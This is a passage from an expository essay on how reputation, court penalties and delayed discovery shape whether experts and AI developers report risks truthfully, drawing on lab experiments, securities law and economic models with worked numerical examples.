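These narrow ranges come from the kind of evidence the model assumes. If evidence follows a normal distribution, the expert can always say whether it points above or below what people expected. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's worked examples, she can also always convey something if she knows her own ability. The finding that reports lose information about the strength of the evidence is more robust, though Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a case with three messages.

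Adding more experts does not solve the problem. When experts report in turn on the same question, each one hears the earlier reports, and the audience becomes more confident. Eventually the audience is so confident that the next expert would give the expected answer whatever she had found, so the audience stops learning before it reaches certainty. For example, if five evaluators in a row call a model safe, the last few reports may have added no information.

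Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though some of their behaviour departed from it.

### How a good reputation can free an adviser

The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's work cares only about looking competent. The adviser in Schottmüller's *Too good to be truthful* (2016) also earns a bonus for recommending a particular option, as a financial adviser might. Each period, one option suits the client and one carries the bonus, and these are the same only by chance. The client sees whether the recommendation suited him and can dismiss the adviser, but he does not know whether she is competent or guessing.

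In Schottmüller's numerical example there are three options, and a competent adviser's first choice suits the client 90% of the time.

- If the client thinks that she is less than 35% likely to be competent, he dismisses her.
- Between 35% and 75%, a competent adviser always recommends her first choice. Bad outcomes could cost her the job, and with it the future bonuses.
- Above 75%, she usually recommends the bonus option even when she expects it to suit him badly. The client dismisses her with some probability after a bad outcome.

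When the client is almost certain that his adviser is competent, her advice suits him only about 34% of the time, barely more often than a random choice would. Good advisers are sometimes unlucky, so one bad outcome hardly changes his opinion of her, and she loses little by causing one. The client knows this, and the possibility that he will dismiss her after a bad outcome is just enough to stop her from ignoring his interests entirely. In the example, he keeps a competent adviser for fewer than seven periods on average, whatever he thought of her at the start.

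Mathevet and colleagues also found that a sender lies more as its reputation for honesty improves. But here the reputation is for skill, which gives the adviser an innocent explanation for each failure. The adviser loses too. In the example, she would earn more if she could commit to always recommending her first choice, because the client would then never leave. She cannot commit to this because he never sees what she really thought. The effect would weaken if the adviser were very patient, and disappear if she had no bonus to pursue.

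A developer with a reputation for careful testing may be in a similar position. After an accident, people who think highly of its skill will blame bad luck more, so it loses less by cutting corners.

### What people do when some lies are deniable

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested whether reputation reduces lying or only changes which lies people tell. Their experiment in Lyon had 162 participants, half playing project managers and half investors, over 27 rounds.

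In each round a manager saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of bearing a star, and told the investor how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens, and the computer then turned over one of the three cards at random. An investor who had invested ended with 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it didn't. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed.

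A blank card exposed a manager who had claimed three stars, but a manager who had claimed two could never be exposed in a single round, because that claim allowed for one blank.

In one version, each manager met a randomly chosen investor every round. In the other, each manager kept the same investor throughout and so had a reputation to protect. For managers who lied at least once, the table shows how often they told each lie when their cards allowed it.

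| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" when there are none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| "Three" when there is one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| "Three" when there are two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| "Two" when there are fewer, or "one" when there are none | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation almost eliminated the lies that were likely to be discovered but had little effect on the deniable ones. The small fall in the last row could easily be chance. The share of all announcements that were false dropped from 50% to 31%, so reputation still made the managers more truthful overall.

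Some managers had clearly worked out which lies were risky. Among managers who lied at all, 47% of those with a fixed investor claimed three stars only when it was true and otherwise told only deniable lies, compared with 9% of those with changing investors. In fixed pairs, this strategy also earned more than the alternatives, at 203 tokens a round compared with 172.

The people making the reports had learned from investors' reactions to be careful. In fixed pairs, investors put money in 16% of the time in the round after a proven lie, compared with 63% after an equally bad result with no proven lie.

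Investors could have caught deniable liars by counting blank cards over many rounds. When a manager says "two", the card will be blank a third of the time if the report is honest and two-thirds of the time if there is really only one star. Best and Quigley's mediator collects this kind of evidence. Tergiman and Villeval found that investors punished a single undeniable contradiction, but found no clear sign that they reacted to a suspicious pattern of blanks.

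As a result, a clean record was weak evidence of honesty in the fixed pairs. By the end, 26 of the 39 managers in those pairs had never been exposed, but only one of the 26 had never lied. Among the 42 managers who met a new investor each round, 14 had clean records, and seven of those 14 had never lied. The numbers are small, but the direction makes sense, since people who care about their record choose lies that won't spoil it.

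The experiment provides weaker evidence about how much deniable lies hurt investors. Investors earned about 154 tokens a round in fixed pairs and 152 otherwise, but they would have averaged 165 by investing every time, whatever the manager said. Some of the shortfall came from investors who distrusted good projects. A deniable lie would do more damage in a market where most projects were bad.

### Ratings and a disclosed conflict of interest

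An experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) seems at first to contradict this. Clients chose between two jars of coins that only their advisers could see, relying on the advisers' estimates of what each was worth. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked her, and 50 cents more if the client then took jar A. Clients then learned the value of the jar they took and the approximate value of the other, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Later clients saw the average ratings and strongly preferred advisers with more stars.

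An adviser can easily pass off an inflated estimate of a jar's value as an honest mistake. Yet when clients did not know about the advisers' 50-cent bonus, advisers showed no bias towards the jar that paid it. When clients knew, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus. Clients had little chance of noticing a difference that small, because the jars held about $18 on average and people guessing without any bonus were typically about $3 too low. Clients gave the biased advisers similar ratings and were, if anything, more likely to take jar A.

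Deck and Tracy suggest that advisers felt entitled to favour themselves once they had given fair warning. The ratings worked the same way in both versions, so they can't explain why advisers were honest in one and not in the other. Conscience seems the more likely reason, as it was for the mild sellers in *Toolflation*. Every version had ratings, so the experiment can't show how much the ratings contributed. The bias is also uncertain, since it was measured in 18 advisers and is only marginally significant in the most cautious analysis.

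### Claims that one observation can contradict

Reputation works best on statements that a single later observation could prove false. If a developer reports that a model failed 12 of 400 attempts at a dangerous task, an outside evaluator with the logs can check the count. A developer that wants people to believe its reports next year has good reason to get this number right.

A developer's claim that "the risk is very low" is closer to "two stars". Later events rarely contradict such a claim, so the developer can overstate its confidence without producing evidence that would prove it did. An audience could in principle compare many such claims with what followed, but the investors in Lyon didn't do this even in a simple game with a fixed partner.

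Concern for reputation distorts honest evaluators' reports about risk in a different way. An evaluator who thinks a model is safe may hesitate to say so if people suspect her of favouring the industry. An evaluator who sees a small but real chance of disaster may keep quiet because the disaster probably won't happen and she would then look wrong. Neither evaluator wants to deceive the public, but caring more about their reputations would make their reports less informative.

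The developer can also choose how specific to be. If an exposed error would badly damage its reputation and a vague assurance would do no harm, it will tend to publish fewer numbers and more assurances. An audience that punishes errors in numbers should therefore also trust a developer less when it stops publishing numbers.

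## How does a court-enforced penalty deter false statements, and where does it fail?

A court can punish a developer that has no future business to lose. Suppose the developer and the receiver meet only once and the developer doesn't care about its reputation. It gains 1 by passing off an unsafe release as safe. If it expects a court to make it pay *F* with probability *p*, lying costs it *pF* on average, so it tells the truth when *pF* is at least 1. If *p* is 0.3, the penalty must be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the gain from the lie.

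A larger penalty does harm only because courts sometimes penalise people who told the truth. Let *e* be the chance that a court penalises a true report of "safe". A developer with a safe release earns 1 − *eF* on average by reporting it, so once *eF* exceeds 1, the developer does better to say nothing. To deter lies without also deterring true reports, the penalty must lie between 1/*p* and 1/*e*. The last column below shows how much of its gain of 1 on a safe release a truthful developer keeps when the penalty is only just large enough to deter lies.

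| *p* | *e* | Smallest penalty that deters lies | Largest penalty that does not silence the truthful | What a truthful developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 33 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

A larger penalty can make up for courts that rarely catch anyone, but only if they catch liars much more often than truthful people. Even when *p* is three times *e*, the truthful developer loses a third of its gain, so the best penalty is close to the bottom of the range.

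### How much evidence a court should demand

Courts can change *p* and *e* by requiring more or less evidence, but both usually move in the same direction. Ganuza, Gomez and Penalva (2022), in *Biased Financial Advisers, Regulation, and Transparency*, study an adviser who can recommend either the product that suits the client or one that pays the adviser more. Every client who loses money sues. The court sees imperfect evidence of whether the advice was honest and orders the adviser to repay the loss if the evidence of honesty is too weak. Suitable products sometimes lose money, so honest advisers are also sued.

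If the court demands stronger evidence of honesty, it holds more dishonest advisers liable, but also more honest ones. Ganuza and colleagues prove that no standard of evidence produces honesty if dishonest advice pays too well or the evidence is too poor. In their illustration, suitable products lose money 75% of the time. By my calculation from their figures, the standard that deters dishonesty most makes dishonest advisers pay about 79% of the time and honest ones about 28%. Having to repay the client's loss then deters dishonest advice only if the advice earns the adviser less than about 52% of that loss. Above that level, they suggest direct regulation, such as banning the sale of certain complex products to inexperienced investors.

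If the threat of a penalty deters every false statement, any adviser the court penalises is innocent. But the court can't acquit everyone, because advisers would then have no reason to stay honest. Unlike fines, compensation also makes clients choose less carefully, because they expect the court to repay their losses. This makes bad advice more profitable.

Courts probably err most often on the statements that are hardest to check. Talley (2001), in *Disclosure Norms*, reports critics' argument that judges and juries handle ordinary disputes reasonably well but err more on "soft" or predictive statements, because they have to interpret technical language long after the event, without having been there. An AI developer's risk claims are statements of this kind, so *p* and *e* are likely to be closer together for them than for conduct claims.

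### What the injured party has to prove

US law limits *e* partly by requiring the injured party to prove several things. An investor who sues for securities fraud must prove more than an investor who sues under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells securities to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to stop deceptive advertising with even less proof.

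| What must be proved | Private suit for securities fraud | Section 11 suit | FTC order against deceptive advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement was false or misleading | Yes | Yes | It was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| It was material, meaning important to a reasonable person's decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker knew it was false or was reckless | Yes | No | No |
| The injured party relied on it | Yes, though courts often presume this for widely traded shares | Usually not | No |
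| It caused a loss | Yes | No, but the company can reduce damages by proving that something else caused the loss | No |

Requiring proof of what the speaker knew lets some liars escape, but it can still improve deterrence. Suppose that without this requirement *p* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.3, so the penalty must lie between 2 and 3.3. Now suppose that investors can prove knowledge against 60% of the liars they would otherwise have beaten, and that courts wrongly find knowledge in 20% of the truthful speakers who would otherwise have lost. Then *p* falls to 0.3 and *e* to 0.06, and any penalty between 3.3 and 16.7 will work. A penalty from the old range would now be too low, however, and damages may not rise to the new range because they usually depend on the investor's loss.

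Penalties for misleading consumers can be much smaller than the gain. Rhodes and Wilson (2017), in *False Advertising*, cite the maker of the painkiller Nurofen, which sold four products for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its ordinary version, although they were effectively identical. The company earned an estimated 45 million Australian dollars from this and paid a fine of 6 million. A fine of that size would not deter such a scheme even if the company were certain to pay it.

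### Opinions and sales talk

Vague praise such as "the finest televisions you can buy" is puffery, which courts do not treat as a statement of fact. Opinions are harder to classify. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it under Section 11.

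In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. If a chief executive says that her televisions have the highest resolution on the market after a competitor has overtaken them, her statement is false even if she doesn't know about the competitor. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, the statement is true.

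An opinion can still lead to liability. Suppose an AI developer wrote in a registration statement, "We believe the risk of serious harm is very low." Under the ruling, investors could sue in these cases, provided the matter was important enough to them:

- The developer did not believe what it wrote and the risk was in fact higher.
- It supported the opinion with a false fact, for example by adding "because outside experts tested the model for six weeks" when they had tested it for one.
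- It left out facts about how it had formed the opinion, and these conflicted with what a reasonable investor would assume. It might have run no relevant tests, or its own safety staff might have advised the opposite.

The developer would not have to disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, a company need not mention that one junior lawyer questioned a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

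Justice Antonin Scalia objected to liability for omitting the basis of an opinion. He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough, so a developer that honestly thought a brief check sufficient would not be liable. The majority replied that a company has special knowledge of its own business that ordinary investors lack, and that Section 11 applies whether or not the company meant to deceive. It also rejected Omnicare's broader claim that a sincere opinion can never mislead, because companies could then avoid liability for half-truths by starting sentences with "we believe".

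The majority's rule seems better for safety claims because, as Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) describe in *Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, people who are liable for what they know may choose not to learn. A developer that skips a test cannot know that its model would have failed it, but under the majority's rule it can still be liable for implying that it had checked. However, investors must identify a particular fact that the company left out, usually before they can see its internal documents, and the Court called this "no small task".

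Section 11 also applies only to registration statements, so a customer who relied on a launch post or a system card would need a different legal claim.

### Forecasts

In 1995 Congress gave forecasts a safe harbour, a rule that protects speakers from liability if they meet its conditions. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 78u-5* covers suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the parallel *15 U.S.C. § 77z-2* covers suits under the Securities Act, like the one against Omnicare. A company that already reports to the SEC is not liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if any one of these is true:

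- The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved it with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

Because one condition is enough, good warnings may protect a forecast even if the company knew it was false. The congressional report on the 1995 Act, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, told courts to examine the warnings and not the speaker's state of mind.

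The protection does not apply to initial public offerings or government enforcement actions. It covers financial projections and management's plans, including plans for products, so a prediction that a product will not cause an accident fits the definition less clearly. The statute does not require companies to update a forecast, so a company that stops believing its forecast is not liable under this provision for leaving it uncorrected.

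### When the penalty cannot reach the sender

A company cannot pay more than it has, which limits how much a penalty can deter it. The economist Steven Shavell concluded in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. In the running example, a developer with assets of 2 loses at most 2, however large the official penalty. If *p* is 0.3, the expected cost is 0.6, which is too little to deter a lie. To deter the lie, *p* would have to be at least 0.5.

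Companies short of money may also have the strongest reason to mislead, since a company that expects to fail without raising money risks little more by lying. Spanish savings banks that needed capital sold their own depositors a kind of perpetual junior debt called *preferentes*, which the banks could choose whether to repay. Ganuza and colleagues report that two of the banks issued nearly €8 billion of this debt to about 400,000 investors. Many of the attempts to raise capital failed, and taxpayers had to rescue the banks.

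Section 11 partly addresses this problem by letting investors sue the company's directors and underwriters (the firms that help it sell its securities) as well as the company itself. Underwriters may still be able to pay damages when the company cannot, so they have a reason to check what it says.

Time also weakens the threat. In the US, a private suit for securities fraud must begin within two years after the investor discovers the facts and within five years of the violation. For Section 11 the limits are one year and three years. A sender whose lie stays hidden beyond the longer limit avoids liability in these suits. A penalty also deters less if it comes late. At a δ of 0.9 per year, a penalty five years away deters about 59% as much as an immediate one, so the smallest penalty that deters the lie when *p* is 0.3 rises from 3.3 to about 5.6.

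Many victims never sue, because in the US each side normally pays its own lawyers and a small loss does not justify the expense. Class actions help by combining many small claims. More than 78% of the investors in the two Spanish banks brought claims, but they held an average of about €20,000 of the debt each and could easily see that they had lost it. If only one victim in three sues, *p* and *e* both fall to a third. The penalty must then be three times as large, which makes it more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

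### Vagueness and silence

The threat of a penalty can also lead people to tell vague lies instead of precise ones. Suppose *F* is 5, and a court would penalise a precise lie with a probability of 0.3 but a vague one with a probability of 0.15. The expected penalty is 1.5 for the precise lie, which is more than the developer would gain from it, and 0.75 for the vague one, which is less. The developer will therefore tell the vague lie if the receiver would act on it. A careful receiver would learn to ignore vague assurances, but a credulous one might keep relying on them.

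Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2019), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, model a seller who chooses both how far to slant advice and how precise to make it. Slanting and vagueness increase together when the authorities require more proof before imposing a fine and when more customers are credulous. In an earlier version of the paper, *Vague Lies*, less precise advice makes a conviction harder to obtain but raises the expected fine if the authority finds the seller guilty.

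The way a company presents its information can have a similar effect. In the model of Ganuza and colleagues, clearer information usually benefits the adviser. Clients are better at recognising suitable products, so honesty is more profitable and courts can be more lenient. But an adviser with a strong incentive to give bad advice may prefer to be less transparent if that makes courts err more often. Ganuza and colleagues argue this without a formal proof, but it fits the running example, where the range of penalties that can work disappears as *p* and *e* move closer together. Ganuza and colleagues suggest that courts apply a much stricter standard to opaque advisers, or even make them liable for all of their clients' losses. Regulators could also set a minimum level of transparency.

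Companies can also protect themselves by listing every risk they can think of. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports Atkins's complaint that risk sections are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Legal teams include generic hazards, such as natural disasters, so that nobody can later accuse the company of failing to warn. Investors then learn little from a listed hazard, because it would be there whether or not the company was worried about it. Atkins proposed a general list of risks common to all industries, which companies would not need to repeat. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026), he also floated a safe harbour for companies that do not disclose the effects of widely publicised events.

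Omnicare warned the Supreme Court that companies would stop offering opinions if they could be liable for them. The Court was unconvinced, reasoning that sellers want to sell and can avoid liability by explaining the basis of an opinion or admitting that it is tentative. That reasoning is persuasive for information that helps a sale, but a developer has less commercial reason to volunteer bad news about safety, so the law may have to require its disclosure.

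Reducing liability does not necessarily make companies more forthcoming. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC observed in 1997 that companies had not used the new safe harbour to publish more or better forecasts. Possible explanations were that courts had not yet shown how they would apply it and that companies still feared suits under state law.

### Why the best penalty may be a limited one

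Court error is one reason to limit penalties, but some economists find other reasons even when courts make no mistakes. In Rhodes and Wilson's model, a monopolist knows whether its product is good or bad, and a policymaker chooses the penalty for calling a bad product good. A lower penalty leads to more false advertising, which harms buyers who pay too much for bad products. But the lower penalty also makes buyers trust claims of quality less, so the monopolist has to charge less for good products.

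In one of the paper's examples, half of products are bad. Good products are worth 1.5 more to every buyer than bad ones, and each buyer also has a personal taste for the product worth between 0 and 1. A penalty of 1.25 would stop all false advertising, and good products would sell for 1.5. With a penalty of 0.75, the monopolist advertises half of its bad products as good, and every product advertised as good sells for 1. At this penalty, buyers are on average 30% better off than with no false advertising, and about 6% better off than if the monopolist always lied.

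This is a weak argument for leniency about safety claims. Rhodes and Wilson find that in many cases where bad products are especially harmful, buyers do best with no false advertising. Before it knows the quality of its product, the monopolist also usually prefers a penalty that stops all lying, because buyers will then pay more for a good one. Competition may change this. *Regulating Product Communication* studies fines where firms also compete on price, and finds that both high-quality and low-quality firms may lose from fines on false claims.

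*Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) gives a reason for limiting penalties that bears more directly on safety. A firm may have a good idea of its product's quality but have to pay to be certain, and a regulator may be able to base penalties only on the product's actual quality. Very high penalties then stop good firms from making reasonable claims that they have not fully checked.

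Suppose that 90% of a careful developer's releases are safe, compared with a third of a careless developer's. Each developer knows which kind it is, but must pay 0.5 for a test to learn whether a particular release is safe. The expected penalty for a "safe" report that proves false is 4. The careful developer earns 0.6 on average by reporting "safe" without testing and 0.4 by testing first, so it does not test. The careless developer would lose money whether or not it tested, so it makes no report. Receivers can therefore trust a "safe" report, which is right 90% of the time. If the expected penalty were 8, the careful developer would test every release, and its combined gain with the receiver would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 per release, counting the fine as a transfer to the public rather than a loss.

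The conclusion depends on the harm from an unsafe release, which the example assumes is a loss of 1. If the loss were more than 6, whether to the receiver or to other people, testing would be worth its cost and the higher penalty would be better.

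## What happens to both when the truth comes out rarely, late or never?

In the running example, a δ of 3/4 was enough for honesty because everyone learned after each release whether it had been safe. People often can't detect a real developer's overstated safety claims so reliably. They may never notice a false claim, or may notice it only years later or because of a disaster. The sums below that extend the example to these cases are original arithmetic on Best and Quigley's payoffs, not published results.

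### When most lies stay hidden

Suppose that receivers discover a false report of "safe" with probability *q* and otherwise never find out. If they discover one, they ignore the developer for ever. A lie still earns the developer 1 today. Its future as an honest seller is worth δ/(3(1 − δ)), as before, but a lie now costs it that future only with probability *q*. Honesty pays as long as

*q* × δ / (3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1.

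Multiplying both sides by 3(1 − δ) gives *q*δ ≥ 3 − 3δ. Moving 3δ to the left gives δ(3 + *q*) ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 3/(3 + *q*). The last column of the table gives the fine that would deter the same lie if a court imposed it with the same probability and never punished anyone who told the truth.

| Chance that a lie comes out | Smallest δ that keeps the developer honest | Smallest fine that deters the lie |
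|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 100 |

The middle column is easier to judge as an interest rate. If the developer discounts its earnings at a rate *r* from one release to the next, so that δ = 1/(1 + *r*), the condition becomes *r* ≤ *q*/3. With a *q* of 0.1, *r* can be at most 3.3% per release, and with a *q* of 0.01, at most 0.33%. The rate has to account for the chance that the developer goes out of business as well as the delay in receiving earnings, and few companies are secure enough for it to be that low.

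At a δ of 0.9, the developer's whole future business is worth 3 today. Receivers cannot take away more than that, so a lie is deterred only if its chance of coming out, *q*, is at least one in three. This threshold depends on the developer's prospects. If each release earns 5% more than the last, the future is worth 5.7 and a *q* of about 0.17 is enough. If each earns 5% less, the future is worth about 2 and *q* must be about a half. These figures assume that distrust lasts for ever, which Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt. If receivers forgive the developer after four releases, the penalty falls to 1.03, and even a lie with a 95% chance of coming out is profitable.

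The one in three can be compared with a rough real-world figure. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They present the undetected share as a lower bound, so even fewer may be discovered. Fraud also leaves traces in accounts that auditors read every year. An overconfident statement about a rare danger leaves fewer traces, so its *q* is probably lower.

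The firm's assets limit a fine in the same way. If they are worth 3, *p* has to be at least 1/3, and *p* will usually be lower than *q* because a court also needs proof.

Receivers can raise *q* themselves by auditing. When δ is 0.9, it is enough to thoroughly check a random third of the releases that the developer calls safe. If a check costs *k*, auditing costs *k*/3 per release called safe, against a gain of 1 from accepting it, so it is worthwhile if *k* is below 3. But when the checks work, the developer is honest and they find nothing. A receiver who deals with the developer only once would rather skip the check and rely on everyone else's, so a regulator, an insurer or some lasting group of customers has to pay for the checks.

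Rare discovery can also discourage honest experts. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) studies an expert whose career depends on what people believe about her ability. In one extension, it finds that when the public rarely sees reports of her routine work, a client may wait a long time before the expert is willing to advise at all. Informative reports eventually identify her ability, however rare they are, as long as they keep coming. But this may take longer than a sender cares about the result. At a *q* of 0.1, a developer that lies about every unsafe release is first caught on its tenth lie, on average. If two in three releases are unsafe, that takes about fifteen releases.

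### When the truth comes out years later

Now suppose that every lie comes out, but only after *D* periods. Once the developer has told one lie, exposure is certain, and receivers can desert it only once. It therefore has nothing more to lose by lying about every unsafe release until then. It earns 1 per release for *D* releases, counting the first, and nothing afterwards. Today that is worth

1 + δ + … + δ^(*D* − 1) = (1 − δ^*D*) / (1 − δ).

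If it admits that today's release is unsafe and stays honest, it can expect δ/(3(1 − δ)). Honesty is at least as good when 1 − δ^*D* ≤ δ/3, or

δ^*D* ≥ 1 − δ/3.

When *D* is 1, this gives the original threshold of 3/4. When δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.7, so a delay of three periods satisfies the condition (0.9³ = 0.729) but a delay of four does not (0.9⁴ = 0.656).

| Delay before the first lie comes out | What a liar earns at δ = 0.9 (honesty earns 3) | Smallest δ that keeps the developer honest |
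|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 periods | 1.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 periods | 2.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 periods | 3.44 | 0.91 |
| 10 periods | 6.51 | 0.96 |

Releasing more often strengthens reputation when lies are exposed quickly, but it helps little when exposure takes a fixed number of years. If the developer discounts its profits by 10% a year and releases once a year, it stays honest with a delay of three years. If it releases once a month, the longest delay at which it stays honest is still only about 3.8 years, because a dishonest developer can also tell more lies before the truth comes out.

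Receivers who can make this calculation know that the developer would lie, so they ignore its reports from the beginning. As a result, even a developer that wanted to be honest loses its sales.

The person who decides what to publish may care even less about a distant exposure than the company does. If a manager has a 10% chance of leaving between one release and the next, and does not care what happens to the company after he leaves, his own δ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This is high enough to keep him honest if lies come out at once, but a delay of two periods requires 0.85, so he lies. The company's owners would have stayed honest even with a delay of three periods. A manager who knows that he will leave before the truth comes out loses nothing by lying.

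The company can hold back some of a manager's pay until the truth would have come out. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, pay he receives in five years is worth 59% of its face value to him now, so the pay he stands to lose must be about 1.7 times what he gains from a lie to deter it. This works only if the company's owners want him to be honest, and they also gain from his lies when the truth takes four or more periods to come out.

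A late fine loses value in the same way, so after *D* years *F* has to be at least 1/(*p*δ^*D*). With a *p* of 0.3 and a δ of 0.9, the smallest effective fine rises from 3.3 to 9.6 after a ten-year delay and to 27 after twenty years. In one case, more than a decade passed before the public learned what the chemical company DuPont knew about a toxic substance it released from a plant in West Virginia.

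Fines have two advantages over reputation, though, when the truth comes out late. A court can fine each lie separately, so a developer that has told one lie still has a reason not to tell another. A court can also add interest. At a δ of 0.9, interest of about 11% a year cancels the effect of the delay, since 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1. Interest does not help if the time limit for suing has passed or the company no longer exists.

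### When nobody ever learns whether a report was true

If a lie never comes out, *q* is 0 and no δ below 1 makes the developer honest in the way described so far. But receivers can still respond to the reports themselves. Suppose the developer loses some future business each time it reports "safe", whether or not the report is true. If the loss is the right size, the developer gains nothing by saying "safe" when the release is unsafe.

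In *Goodwill in communication*, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) study an expert who advises a decision maker over time. He never learns how good her advice was, and she never learns how far he followed it. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that this relationship is equivalent to cheap talk in which the expert can also burn money, meaning that she can destroy some of her own payoff, up to a cap, to back up what she says. In an ongoing relationship, she can do this by giving up goodwill, and the cap exists because the relationship is worth only so much to her. They also find that an ongoing relationship often helps, but without feedback on the advice, it never gives the expert as much as she could get by committing in advance to a rule for what she reports.

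*Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Like the developer in the example, its senders care only about what the receiver does, and the receiver never gets any evidence about past reports. Margaria and Smolin (2017) prove that if both sides are patient enough, the receiver can still make perfectly informed decisions in almost every period.

Their method requires a long-term receiver, such as a government agency. In the running example, the agency would promise the developer that over time it will accept one release in three, whatever the developer reports. It believes the reports for, say, 100 releases and counts how many it accepts. Then it ignores the reports and refuses every release if it has accepted too many, or accepts every release if it has accepted too few, until the total is back to one in three. A lie only gains an early acceptance that the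 agency later offsets with a refusal, so the developer may as well tell the truth.

The corrections take up few releases. An honest developer will have about 33 safe releases in 100, usually within five either way. Each excess acceptance takes three refusals to correct, and each missing one takes one and a half blind acceptances. Ignoring discounting, corrections take about eight releases on average, so the agency acts on true reports for roughly 100 of every 108 releases. This share is higher over longer stretches because the typical deviation grows more slowly than the number of releases.

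Margaria and Smolin illustrate the idea with a planner who allocates a resource between two regions, each with a representative who always wants it. The planner guarantees each region its share over the long run and asks the representatives where the resource would do more good. Now and then the planner stops consulting them for a while and brings the shares back to their targets.

Kuvalekar and colleagues reach a less hopeful result, probably because the sender in their model sees less. In the planner's case, everyone observes where the resource went, so a representative knows whether the planner has kept the bargain. An expert who cannot tell whether anyone follows her advice lacks that assurance. A developer can see whether a customer bought its model, but not how much the customer relied on its safety claims.

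The hidden facts must also keep changing. Margaria and Smolin give an example in which a single fact never changes and no information gets through, even if the receiver can commit in advance to how it will respond. Suppose, in the running example, that the developer's releases are either all safe, with probability 1/3, or all unsafe. To make the developer indifferent between the two reports, the agency has to accept the same share *V* of releases after either one. On average it then gains *V*/3 from the safe case and loses 2*V*/3 from the unsafe one, so it does best to accept nothing. This condition matters a great deal for safety claims, because whether a developer's basic method of controlling its models works is much closer to a permanent fact than whether one release passed a filter test.

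The scheme also works only if the developer doesn't care which releases the agency accepts. Even a slight preference can ruin it. If a safe release earned the developer 1 and an unsafe one earned 1.1 because it saved the cost of safeguards, the developer would use its guaranteed acceptances on unsafe releases. Another problem is that two in three of the releases the agency accepts to correct the total are unsafe. A city could defend an occasional misallocated grant this way, but hardly any agency could defend approving dangerous products to keep a promise to their maker.

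### Rewarding the less profitable answer

Customers who come and go can use a similar method if there are several experts to choose from. *Experts and Their Records* (Frankel and Schwarz, 2009) describes a market in which each expert, such as a mechanic, chooses between a major and a minor treatment. Customers see which treatments each expert has performed before, but never whether they were necessary. An expert earns 1 for a major treatment and a smaller amount, *r*, for a minor one.

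Customers can keep an expert honest by returning more often when her last treatment was the less profitable one. Suppose that *r* is 0.4 and the expert's discount factor is 0.9. If customers never return after a major treatment, performing one is worth 1 to her. If they return two times in three after a minor treatment, performing one is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 2/3 × 1, which is also 1. The expert has no reason to prefer either, so she can do what the customer needs. Choosing experts with a balanced record would not work. An honest expert will have performed both treatments in about the right proportion, but other experts could match that record by choosing whichever treatment made it look balanced.

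Frankel and Schwarz prove that such an honest equilibrium exists if and only if the discount factor is at least 1 − *r*. In the running example, a developer that admits a release is unsafe earns nothing, so *r* is 0 and the discount factor would have to be 1. The method can therefore help only if the developer earns something by answering honestly. If it could sell an older, safe model at 60% of the profit, *r* would be 0.6 and the discount factor would need to be at least 0.4.

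Those rules include the assumption that a customer who has chosen an expert must accept whatever treatment the expert picks. Frankel and Schwarz contrast their model with an earlier one in which customers can stay away and some mechanics want to help. In that earlier model, the good mechanics perform needless tune-ups to prove that they are not the kind who always sell a new engine, so customers see no point in coming and the market collapses. The honest expert in Morris's model faces the same problem.

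Customers also need to know how profitable each treatment is. Frankel and Schwarz show that if only the experts know this, the experts cannot be honest in every period, although patient ones can be honest in almost all of them. Outsiders know little about what an AI developer gains by releasing a model a few months earlier, so it is not clear how they would set the reward.

### Testing an expert by ignoring the advice

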